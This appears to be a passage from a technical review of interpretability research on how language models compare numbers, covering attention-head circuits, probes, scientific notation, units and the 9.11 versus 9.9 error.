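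This suggests that the particular heads in GPT-2's circuit matter less than the jobs they do. However, Tigges and colleagues examined the algorithm most closely on another task, indirect object identification, so their results on the year task are better evidence that the ability develops in a consistent way than that every Pythia model compares years as GPT-2 does.

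## Circuits that answer direct comparison questions in newer models

A direct question such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" contains two complete numbers, so the model has to bring information about both to one position before it can answer. Bhardia and colleagues looked for the components that do this in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers and made each corrupt prompt by swapping the two numbers. They found the clearest circuit in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each.

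### From digits to "Yes" and "No" in Qwen2.5-3B

Patching at each position showed that the first digit of each number matters most. With random pairs, almost any method of comparison would give this result. The first digits differ in 89% of pairs, and when they differ, they determine which number is greater. A model that compared the numbers' sizes rather than their digits would also depend most on the first digits, because changing the first digit changes a four-digit number by at least 1,000.

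Bhardia and colleagues then patched the attention heads one at a time at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They repeated this with two-digit and eight-digit numbers. A score of 1 would mean the patch fully restored the clean answer.

| Head | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 24.7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 24.0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
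| 26.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The same two heads have the highest scores at every number length, so the model probably uses one mechanism for all lengths. The increase in their scores with length is harder to interpret because the scores are relative to the model's decision margin. They would also rise if the heads contributed the same amount but the margin shrank for longer numbers.

Path patching between heads, and from heads to neurons, gave this route:

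1. Head 19.0 affects head 20.12 (score 0.08).
2. Head 20.12 affects heads 24.5 (0.15) and 24.7 (0.10).
3. Head 24.5 is the main head feeding neuron 9475 in layer 30, which favours " Yes".
4. Head 24.7 is the main head feeding neuron 8338 in layer 31, which favours " No".

The two neurons have direct logit attribution scores of 2.34 and −2.23, which measure how much each neuron's output raises " Yes" relative to " No".

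Head 20.12 has the largest effect on heads 24.5 and 24.7, but it is not among the ten highest-scoring heads at the last position, most likely because it works at an earlier position. If it wrote its output at the last position, patching it there should have changed the answer through heads 24.5 and 24.7. That effect would probably have put it in the top ten, where the lowest score is only 0.02. Heads 24.5 and 24.7 may therefore be retrieving a result, or part of one, that the model computed at an earlier position.

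### "Greater" or "Yes"

Swapping the numbers changes both whether the first one is greater and what the correct answer is. A head that encodes "the first number is greater" would therefore get the same patching scores as a head that encodes "the answer is yes".

Bhardia and colleagues also found that the head outputs for the two kinds of prompt form separate groups along the main directions of variation. They steered models by pushing a head's output along its first principal component, and conclude from their interventions that the Qwen heads play a causal role in writing a "greater than" signal. Steering can show that a direction affects the answer, but not that it means "greater", because pushing along a "yes" direction would also raise the logit of " Yes".

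Changing the sign in the question would help show whether head 24.5 encodes the answer or whether the first or second number is greater. "Is 1987 > 1923?" and "Is 1923 < 1987?" both have the answer " Yes", but the first number is greater only in the first question. Patching the head's output from the first question into the second should change nothing if the head encodes the answer, but should push the model towards " No" if it encodes which number is greater.

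### The other five models

The table gives the two highest head scores at the last position for each model, using four-digit numbers.

| Model | Layers | Top head | Its score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
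| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues argue that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. Part of their evidence is the layer at which PCA of the residual stream separates the two kinds of prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation was absent in the input to layer 18 but present afterwards, which suggests that head 18.15 writes the signal. In Llama, the separation appeared by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, it began around layer 18, seven layers before the top head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the top heads in Llama and Gemma pass on and amplify an existing signal.

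The rest of their evidence, that no head stands out sharply in Llama or Gemma, holds only for Gemma. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one, while the largest such ratio in the Qwen models is about 2.0. Llama's top head also scores slightly higher than the top head in Qwen2.5-7B, where five heads score above 0.10. By these figures, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit is more spread out than Llama's.

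Bhardia and colleagues used path patching only on the Qwen models because they judged the Llama and Gemma heads too indistinct. They therefore didn't test whether earlier heads in Llama feed head 15.4 the way head 20.12 feeds heads 24.5 and 24.7. Heads 13.21 and 14.24 are candidates, since they have the second- and fourth-highest scores in Llama.

The PCA evidence is also limited, because a signal can control the answer while contributing little to the total variation. Fitting a linear probe for the answer at each layer and position would better test when the signal first appears.

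They also report sensitivity to the leading digit across models. In Llama, however, the leading token contains three digits and is enough to decide 99.9% of random pairs, so the token's importance is weak evidence about the first digit.

### Head numbers that disagree

Bhardia and colleagues' paper gives conflicting numbers for some heads. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text refers to head 18.5, but the table of scores, the figures and the path patching results all use 18.15, so 18.5 is probably a misprint.

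The conflict for Qwen3-4B could be more serious. Head 22.5 has the highest patching score, but the list of connections has head 22.6 instead, which isn't among the ten highest-scoring heads. The strongest connection into 22.6 scores only 0.007, compared with 0.15 for the strongest connection into head 24.5 in Qwen2.5-3B. If 22.6 is a misprint for 22.5, the model's most important head gets almost no input from other heads. If it isn't, the researchers traced the wrong head.

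The evidence for a shared structure is stronger in Qwen3-1.7B. Head 13.11 affects head 15.9 with a score of 0.40, and head 15.9 affects heads 17.1 (0.25) and 17.11 (0.15). As in Qwen2.5-3B, the head that starts the strongest connection, here 13.11, is not in the top ten at the last position. Head 17.11 feeds a neuron that favours " Yes", but the neuron that most favours " No" gets its largest input from head 17.9, which is in neither the top ten nor the list of connections.

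The evidence for a single Qwen circuit therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. In all four models the top head is between 61% and 67% of the way through the layers, but a similar depth doesn't show that the heads have the same function.

### Checking a price in Alpaca

An earlier study, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), suggested that a model can finish a comparison before the last position and then carry the result forward. The study used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The instruction was to say yes only if an item's price was between two given amounts. For example, if the bounds are $2.00 and $6.00 and the price is $6.50, the answer is no.

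They considered four algorithms that would always give the right answer:

- check whether the price is above the lower bound, store the result as a yes-or-no variable, and use it with the upper bound to answer;
- store two such variables, one for each bound, and answer yes if both are true;
- find the midpoint of the bounds and check whether the price is within half the bracket's width of it;
- store the two bounds together as one interval and check whether the price falls inside it.

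To test an algorithm, the researchers swapped part of a hidden state between two prompts and checked whether Alpaca's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. In this example, the prompt above is the base, and the source prompt has bounds of 1.00 and 5.00 and a price of 3.00. If Alpaca stores "below the upper bound" as a variable, swapping in its value from the source makes it true, and the answer should change to yes. If Alpaca stores the midpoint, the swap replaces 4.00 with 3.00, but the price of 6.50 is still too far away, so the answer should stay no.

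The difficulty is finding the part of the hidden state to swap, since a variable can be spread over thousands of coordinates. Distributed alignment search solves this by learning a rotation R that gathers the variable into a few coordinates:

new state = R⁻¹( m · R(source state) + (1 − m) · R(base state) )

Here m is a mask with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each to keep. Training adjusts R to make the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The version Wu and colleagues introduced also learns how many coordinates to swap.

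The table gives the highest share of swaps after which Alpaca's answer matched the prediction, and the approximate share with a random rotation.

| Proposed algorithm | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the two algorithms with bound checks match its behaviour about as well as they could. The variables don't simply encode the final answer. If prices and bounds are spread fairly evenly, transferring only the source prompt's answer would match the lower-bound algorithm on about two-thirds of swaps, well below the 90% that Wu and colleagues found.

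A learned rotation has 16.8 million parameters, so it might create a pattern that the model doesn't use. The best check is to test it on new prompts. A rotation trained with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 (a 95% match). One trained on "yes" and "no" also transferred to "True" and "False" (an 83% match), although it worked less well in the top layers at the last position. In a LLaMA model with random weights, the method reached at most 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on new prompts.

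The bound checks were clearest around layer 10 of 32, just after the price, and appeared at the last position only later. Head 20.12's absence from the last position suggests the same order in Qwen2.5-3B. Alpaca may still use some other algorithm that makes similar predictions, since Wu and colleagues could test only the ones they thought of. Each variable also took up 5 to 10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, which is enough to hold much more than a single yes or no.

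### Where Qwen2.5-7B makes the comparison

Hindupur and colleagues used the same kind of search to find out how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes a sentence with the larger of two numbers. They found most of the comparison's steps, which all occur before layer 18, where Bhardia and colleagues place the start of the signal.

At layer 13, the first number's position encodes its size along one direction. Head 14.14 attends to that position whatever the number is and copies the size to the second number's position, where it adds to what is already there:

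x = v₁ · f₁(first number) + v₂ · f₂(second number)

The functions f₁ and f₂ turn the two numbers into distances along the directions v₁ and v₂, which are nearly at right angles. If the function and direction were the same for both numbers, the model would have only the sum of the two distances, and 60 followed by 10 would look the same as 10 followed by 60. Head 14.14 prevents this by copying the first number onto a new direction.

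The MLPs then compare the two sizes in two stages. Neurons in layer 14 respond only to particular ranges. For example, a neuron may compare the numbers only when both fall within a certain region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results and respond positively whenever the second number is greater. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 comparison neurons, six in each layer. When they held these neurons fixed, changing the two sizes had much less effect on the answer. As in GPT-2 small, a head brings in a number and MLPs make the comparison.

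After layer 15, a single direction encodes which number is greater, but the result is still at the second number's position and the model has to move it to the last position. If Bhardia and colleagues looked only at the last position, this could explain why they saw no signal entering layer 18. Head 18.15 would then move the result, much as they say the top heads do in Llama and Gemma.

Qwen might handle the two tasks differently because their wording differs. Other evidence from yes-or-no questions supports this. In El-Shangiti et al.'s birth-year questions, altering the second person's year changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers only before about layer 16, by which point the model had apparently finished using that year. The effect also ended around layer 16 in Mistral 7B, and it faded about halfway through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B. The Qwen result is the least certain of these, because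 the model answered at most 58% of the questions correctly with any prompt.

A direct test would patch the second number's last digit at layer 16 in Bhardia and colleagues' questions. If the answer changes, the comparison was complete or nearly complete before head 18.15 acted.

Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen extends the same procedure to three numbers. At the second number, it computes whether that number is greater than the first, and at the third, whether that number is the greatest of the three. A head at the last position combines the two results. If neither is true, the first number must be the greatest.

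### Do the model families compare numbers differently?

If Qwen's top heads mostly carry a finished result, Bhardia and colleagues may have found a difference in timing. The result reaches the last position about 40% of the way through Llama's and Gemma's layers and about 65% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's. All three models could still compare the numbers by the same steps.

Even within a single model, different components are weak evidence of different methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits that an automated search found in five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which only the frequency of the copied tokens varied. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found for one frequency group usually helped with the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.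 Researchers can't exchange connections between Qwen and Llama, but they could look in Llama for the steps that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) proposes that the design of the attention layers is another reason why some circuits are more concentrated than others. Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share the vectors used to find and read information at each position. Venkatesh had to disable one to six heads in Qwen to do 80% of the possible damage on three tasks. In Pythia, the same damage on copying and factual recall usually required disabling dozens. None of the tasks involved comparing numbers, and the two model families also differ in their training.

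Grouped-query attention can't explain why Qwen would differ from Llama 3 and Gemma 2, because all three use it. It may help explain why heads 24.0, 24.4, 24.5 and 24.7 of Qwen2.5-3B are all in the top ten, since they belong to the same group of eight and so read from the same vectors.

The wording of the question could matter as much as the model family. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly said 9.11 was greater than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answered correctly in a plainer one. Replacing the outputs of layer 10's attention heads with those from the plainer format corrected the answer. According to Sandoval, replacing the outputs of any eight even-numbered heads was enough, but replacing those of odd-numbered heads never worked.

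That pattern is hard to believe because head numbers are arbitrary labels. Swapping two heads in the same group, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Even if exactly half of the 32 heads handled the comparison, the chance that they would be the even-numbered ones is below one in a million, so a flaw in the experiment is more likely. The 1,000 trials for each format add little evidence, since they repeated one question at a setting that should always produce the same answer. Of the five pairs Sandoval tried, the model got two wrong in the question-and-answer format, and the patch corrected only one of them, 9.8 and 9.11.

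### How little these tests reveal about close numbers

A model could ignore half the digits in random four-digit pairs and still do well at comparing them. The table gives the expected score for a model that compares only the leading digits and guesses when they match.

| Digits compared | Expected score |
|---|---|
| First | 94.4% |
| First two | 99.4% |
| First three | 99.9% |

The six models in Bhardia and colleagues' test scored between 98.1% and 99.8%, no better than a model that ignored the last digit.

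The search for heads can also miss a head that matters only for rare pairs. Suppose a model used a special head for pairs that match in their first three digits, such as 4441 and 4443. About one in 900 random pairs match this way. Even if patching that head fully restored the answer for every such pair, its average score would be about 0.001, roughly a twentieth of the score of the tenth-ranked head in Qwen2.5-3B.

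Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, avoided this by grouping pairs by how close the two quantities were and sampling evenly from the groups. They found that accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal. Their quantities had units, which makes the task harder, but the same sampling would work for plain numbers.

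In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues deliberately left out difficult cases by using only brackets between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because the model made errors outside that range. Every price inside a narrower bracket is close to a bound, as is every price outside a wider one. Alpaca may therefore have trouble with prices near a bound, though it could also make errors because one answer is much more common than the other at those widths.

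Hindupur and colleagues' results give a more specific reason to expect the gap between the numbers to matter. When they moved the hidden state around the plane formed by v₁ and v₂, the probability of each answer depended mainly on the distance from the line where the model switches between answers. Close numbers fall near this line, so their decision margins should be smaller. The margin should follow the difference between the numbers if f₁ and f₂ are linear, or their ratio if f₁ and f₂ are logarithmic. But the layer 14 neurons each handle a limited range, and together they could make the change near the line much steeper.

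The two numbers in every tested pair had different first digits. Researchers could test whether Qwen uses the same mechanism for numbers with the same first digit by patching head 14.14 and the 12 comparison neurons on pairs such as 41 and 43 and recording the raw margins.

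## Comparing numbers in different notations and units

Writing 570 as 5.7 × 10² doesn't change its distance from 580, but the digits of the two numbers no longer line up. A model can't compare them from left to right until it has accounted for the exponent. Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m requires a similar conversion between units. Models make far more mistakes on such pairs than on plain numbers, which gives researchers more errors to study, but some of those errors come from the conversion rather than from how close the two values are.

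### Three probes for one comparison

Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from 2 to 9 digits and rewrote one randomly chosen number in each pair in scientific notation. They kept 1,600 of these 11,200 pairs for the final test. With one worked example in the prompt, the models named the larger number only 50 to 70% of the time.

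When both numbers were in the same notation, accuracy was 100%. Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B erred on 3 to 8% of pairs of whole numbers that differ in one digit, so the perfect score may depend on the choice of pairs, the wording or the worked example.

Linear probes did much better than the models' own answers. Yuchi and colleagues fitted three kinds, each with its own weights w and constant c:

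size of each number: log₂ n ≈ w · h(n) + c

log ratio: log₂(a/b) ≈ w · h(end) + c

which is larger: p(a > b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(end) + c)))

Here h(n) is the hidden state at the last token of the number n, and h(end) is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The researchers ranked two numbers with the size probe by comparing its predictions for them. With the log-ratio probe, they checked whether the prediction was above zero. The third probe, a classifier, ranks the numbers directly and was right on 93.5 to 98.9% of test pairs.

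| Probe | Accuracy as the ratio of the two numbers nears 1 |
|---|---|
| Size of each number | falls below a ratio of 2 and reaches chance below about 1.15 |
| Log ratio | also falls, but stays above the size probe at every ratio |
| Which is larger | similar to the log-ratio probe in three models, much better on close pairs in the other four |

The size probe does surprisingly badly on close pairs, given that its median error on the synthetic questions was only 2.3% in Mistral-7B. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that median, the probe would correctly rank two numbers that differ by 10% about 98% of the time. Perhaps the probe is much less accurate for one notation than the other. Tiny errors on the half of the numbers in the better notation could then keep the median low, but every comparison would include a number in the worse one. The analysis by ratio also used a version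 of the data with extra decimals, which may have made the task harder.

Other results suggest that language models represent size in only partly the same way in the two notations. A size probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted to ordinary numbers explained 56% of the variance in the size of numbers in scientific notation, and a probe fitted the other way round explained 34%. A probe fitted to both explained more than 99.8%. So one direction works for both notations, but fitting a probe to one notation alone doesn't recover it. On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error rose to 19%.

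### Whether the probe does the comparing

The classifier's high accuracy seems to show that the models have compared the two numbers and then failed to report the result. But a linear probe can do the comparison itself. Suppose the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains the two sizes along separate directions:

h(end) = v₁ · log₂ a + v₂ · log₂ b

If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, a probe with weights w = v₁ − v₂ gets:

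w · h(end) = log₂ a − log₂ b

The result is positive whenever a is larger. The probe would rank every pair correctly even if the model had only stored both sizes and never compared them. Hindupur and colleagues found a state of almost exactly this form at the second number's position in Qwen2.5-7B, where it comes before the neurons that make the comparison.

The same argument applies to digits, because a probe could weight each digit by its place and subtract one number's total from the other's. With 8,000 labelled training pairs, it has plenty of data for learning such weights.

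Four models' classifiers stayed accurate on close pairs, which is the best evidence that some models do compare the numbers. If the hidden state held only noisy estimates of the two numbers' sizes, the classifier should have trouble with the same pairs as the log-ratio probe. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these four models presumably compare the numbers.

However, the two probes also have different training objectives. The log-ratio probe minimises squared error over all ratios, so it may be less accurate near a ratio of 1 in order to fit distant pairs better. The classifier only has to get the sign of the log-ratio right. This difference alone could make the classifier more accurate on close pairs, though it's unclear why it would do so in only four models.

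A simple control would be to put the same two numbers in a prompt that doesn't ask which is larger, such as a list of two measurements. If a classifier trained on that prompt is just as accurate, its accuracy has little to do with the model answering the question. A stronger test would be to shift the hidden state along the classifier's direction and check whether the model's stated answer changes. Yuchi and colleagues didn't run this test.

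### Why the stated answers were so poor

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever the values were, which guarantees an accuracy of about 50%. Ignoring the exponent gives the same result. A model that compared 5.7 with 580, for example, would usually pick the number written without one, which is larger in about half the pairs. An accuracy of 50% could therefore mean either that a model has no information about the numbers' sizes or that it follows a fixed habit.

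To find the source of the preference for the second number, Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example. Llama-2-7B then switched completely, always choosing the position that was correct in the example. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same tendency more weakly. The researchers attribute the preference for the second number to an example with the correct answer in second place, but the one-shot examples in their paper have it in first place. The printed prompts may not be the ones they used.

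Giving the models up to five examples, with the correct answer alternating between the two positions, improved all of them. It also removed the position bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. But when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models still scored close to chance. This is better evidence than the original scores that close numbers are hard, since a position bias can no longer explain most of the errors.

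GPT-4.1 scored 94.2% with one example and GPT-4.1-mini scored 92.1%. Both made mistakes at every ratio, but more on close pairs, with 75 to 85% correct when the numbers were within 7% of each other. If the numbers are spread evenly over each length, about 8% of the pairs are that close, so they would account for only one or two of GPT-4.1's 5.8 percentage points of error. Most of its mistakes were therefore probably on pairs further apart, where it is more likely to have converted the notation incorrectly than to have failed to distinguish two close sizes.

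Longer and larger numbers generally lowered the accuracy of the stated answers too, but not that of the probes.

### Training the model with the probe

The original comparison between stated answers and probes is also unequal because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model had one example. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 pairs, which makes the comparison fairer.

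In a second version, they trained the model and a classifier probe together:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

The answer loss penalises the model for writing the wrong number, and the classifier loss penalises it when a linear probe, 90% of the way through the layers, fails to identify the larger number. Training then adjusts the earlier layers so that the probe can identify the larger number more easily.

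| Model | One example | Classifier probe | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
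| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning shrinks the average gap between the probe and the stated answers from 39 percentage points to 5, and in Llama-3.1 the stated answers score higher than the probe. Much of the original gap therefore comes from the probe's training rather than from knowledge the model can't express. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may have taught the models to convert the notation as well as how to answer.

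The probe loss raised the seven models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. Nearly half of the total gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the other six models gained 1.9 points on average. Llama-3.1 answered about ten fewer of the 1,600 test questions correctly.

Yuchi and colleagues take the gain as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the classifier's label is the answer to the question, so the extra loss also trains the model on the same task, a few layers earlier. When they trained the models to encode each number's size more accurately, it didn't help. They suggest that the sizes were already accurate enough. The experiment supports training a model to compare the numbers before its last layers, but it is weaker evidence that encoding their sizes more accurately would improve the answers.

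They also found that models with more accurate probes in the first three layers gave better answers, possibly because models can't use information that only appears in later layers. The accuracy of a model's best probe doesn't predict its answers well. Llama-2's best probe is the second most accurate, but its answers are the second worst. With only seven models, the early-layer correlation could have other causes. For example, the two models that answer best are both built on Qwen.

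### Lengths and masses

Sasaki and colleagues studied a similar conversion with units. For two quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and units u₁ and u₂, they define the Quantity Margin as:

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here s(u) is the size of unit u relative to a base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with the metre as the base, log 110 − log 1.2 is 1.96 and log 0.01 − log 1 is −2. These add up to a margin of about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The Quantity Margin is the logarithm of the true ratio and is different from the model's decision margin.

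They sorted 5,000 questions into 18 groups by this margin and tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. The two groups nearest zero extend to a margin of 0.2, a ratio of 1.58, so "close" pairs here include ones such as 100 cm and 1.5 m, which would be easy to compare as plain numbers.

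Metric lengths were generally easier to compare than imperial ones, and questions that mixed the two systems tended to be the hardest. Converting metres to centimetres only moves the decimal point, while converting miles to yards means multiplying by 1,760. But models may also have seen more metric conversions in training. The drop near zero appeared in every model and with every wording. It appeared in Qwen3, which mostly splits numbers into single digits, and in Olmo 3, which mainly groups digits in threes, so a particular way of splitting numbers can't be the cause.

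### Two cues that cancel out

One explanation is that the models convert both quantities to a common scale, with some noise. Sasaki and colleagues propose instead that the models combine rough cues, mainly which number is larger and which unit is larger. For 5 km and 2 m, the first length has both the larger number and the larger unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first length has the larger number but the second has the larger unit, so the cues conflict.

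One study varied the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units separately, and found that errors were concentrated where the two nearly cancelled out. However, noisy conversion to a common unit would also produce this pattern, because the converted values in those pairs are nearly equal.

A regression analysis separates the two explanations better. Sasaki and colleagues calculated each model's decision margin from the average log probability per token of each answer, then tested how well different sets of features predicted it. The table gives R² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close pairs are those with a Quantity Margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

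| Features | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Among close pairs, the Quantity Margin explains almost none of the variation in the model's preference (R² = 0.02). The narrow range of margins there doesn't fully account for this, because a model that always chose correctly with equal confidence would still give an R² of 0.75 if the margins were evenly spread. Noise could explain the low R², but then the two rough cues wouldn't predict the preference so well.

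In close pairs, the lengths differ by less than a factor of 1.6, while different metric units of length differ by at least a factor of ten. When the units differ, the length with the larger unit therefore always has the smaller number, so each cue can be worked out from the other. When the units are the same, the number cue gives the correct answer.

An R² of 0.76 would fit a model that compares numbers correctly within one unit but consistently favours the larger unit or the larger number when the units differ. Such a model would get only about half of the different-unit pairs right when the two quantities are close in size. The bias wouldn't matter for quantities far apart in size if the model also took rough account of how much the numbers and the units differed. A sharp drop in accuracy near a ratio of 1 can therefore come from a consistent bias, even if the model's representation of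 size has no noise.

The questions about scientific notation have the same structure. With 5.7 × 10² and 580, the visible number makes 580 look greater, while the power of ten makes 5.7 × 10² look greater. These cues conflict whenever both numbers have the same number of digits when written out. A model that relied on rough cues would tend to choose the same notation each time and score about 50%. Sorting Yuchi and colleagues' data by the notation of the chosen number, as well as by its position, would show whether any of the models they tested do this.

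### Interventions on the two differences

Sasaki and colleagues also looked for these differences inside the models, using the search for hidden variables that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca. They learned two parts of the hidden state, one for the difference between the numbers and one for the difference between the units, and replaced each with its value from another prompt. For example, the number part might come from a question about 300 cm and 2 cm, and the unit part from one about 5 mm and 5 m. The model should then answer as if it were comparing 300 mm with 2 m, and choose the second quantity.

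The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model first has all the information it needs. At that position, the answers matched this prediction more often than they matched those of three alternatives: that the model stores each length on a common scale, that it keeps both numbers and both units separate, or that it combines the number difference with two separate units. The ranking was the same in other models and with larger or smaller parts of the hidden state.

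This is good evidence that the models compare number with number and unit with unit before combining the results, but it doesn't show that the combination is rough. The researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two exact differences, which gives the correct answer for the swapped values. A model that performed the conversion perfectly in this order would also pass the test. The evidence for rough cues comes mainly from the regression.

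The comparison with the common-scale account may also depend on position. A model could convert each length at its own unit, then keep only the result of comparing them. By the end of the second unit, the two converted lengths might no longer be separate enough to swap. Sasaki and colleagues say their methods can't identify a unique mechanism.

Regressions fitted to the hidden state at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B-Base recovered the logarithmic margin much more accurately than the plain difference in metres. This is consistent with the logarithmic codes researchers have found for plain numbers. But the plain differences range from fractions of a millimetre to thousands of kilometres, so a linear probe would have trouble recovering them whatever code the model used.

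A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid part of the problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking often converted the units in its reasoning before answering, sometimes in both directions. For easy pairs, it might just state that one quantity was clearly larger.

### Decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9

Some models also fail when both numbers are ordinary decimals. *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number skills, cites the belief that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 as an example of a surprising error. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that shows one way this kind of error can arise. When comparing 9.11 and 9.8, the model wrote that both numbers start with 9 and that 11 is greater than 8, and concluded that 9.11 is larger.

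Judging 9.11 to be greater than 9.8 because 11 is greater than 8 misapplies a rule for whole numbers. When the whole-number parts are equal, the first digit after the decimal point decides which number is greater, unless that digit is the same in both. Here 8 is greater than 1, so 9.8 is greater. A model that stores digits separately can therefore get the answer right or wrong, depending on how it lines them up.

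Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the mistake to tokenisation. If a tokeniser splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, the model may compare only the last tokens and judge 9.11 to be greater. Ni doesn't test this account, and Qwen2.5 is a counterexample to its simplest form. Its tokeniser splits 11 into two digits, but the model still treated them as eleven. The mistake therefore doesn't require a single token for 11, though having one might make it more likely.

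Sandoval's five pairs of decimals show whether the closeness of the two numbers could explain Llama-3.1's errors in the question-and-answer format. A model that read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong.

| Pair | Ratio of larger to smaller | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 1.078 | wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 1.076 | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 1.071 | right |
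| 3.4 and 3.25 | 1.046 | right |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | 1.006 | right |

The model failed on the two pairs with the largest ratios and succeeded on the closest pair, so closeness doesn't explain these errors. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, so the model may have learned something particular about such numbers, but five pairs are too few to be sure.

Sandoval used the logit lens to look for the layer where the right and wrong answers separate, and placed it at layer 25. At that layer, the token "9" was much more likely in a plainer format that gave the right answer than in the question-and-answer format. Sandoval treats this token as the start of 9.8, but 9.11 also starts with 9, so the result can't show when the model chose between them.

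In software versions, book chapters and Bible verses, 9.11 comes after 9.9 (Liang, 2025, *9.9 vs 9.11*). Transluce, a research lab, reported in 2024 that suppressing neurons associated with Bible verses led Llama 3.1 8B to correctly answer whether 9.8 or 9.11 is greater. This result is consistent with the model partly treating the numbers as chapter and verse.

By July 2025, asking whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger no longer reliably produced errors from strong models. In Liang's small test, published on the blog of a company that sells evaluation software, all the models chose 9.9. When Liang asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose 9.9, which is wrong for software. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation treated the numbers as decimals. These models had become better at the usual reading of the question, but they didn't always switch to another reading when the context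 called for it.

Longer decimals are still hard for some newer models. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the tasks from *Number Cookbook*. Claude maintained at least 90% accuracy when comparing much longer decimals than the other two could handle at that level, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni sees this as support for the tokenisation account, but the models also differ in training and size. The results are grouped by the length of the numbers, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from reading many digits and how much from a small gap between the two numbers.

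On numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, extra reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy by only 9 percentage points on a group of tasks that includes comparison and conversion between formats, compared with 29 points on arithmetic and other digit operations. Across all tasks, the model used about 21 times as many tokens per question with extra reasoning, and its accuracy on numbers of normal length fell from 92.5% to 86.4%.
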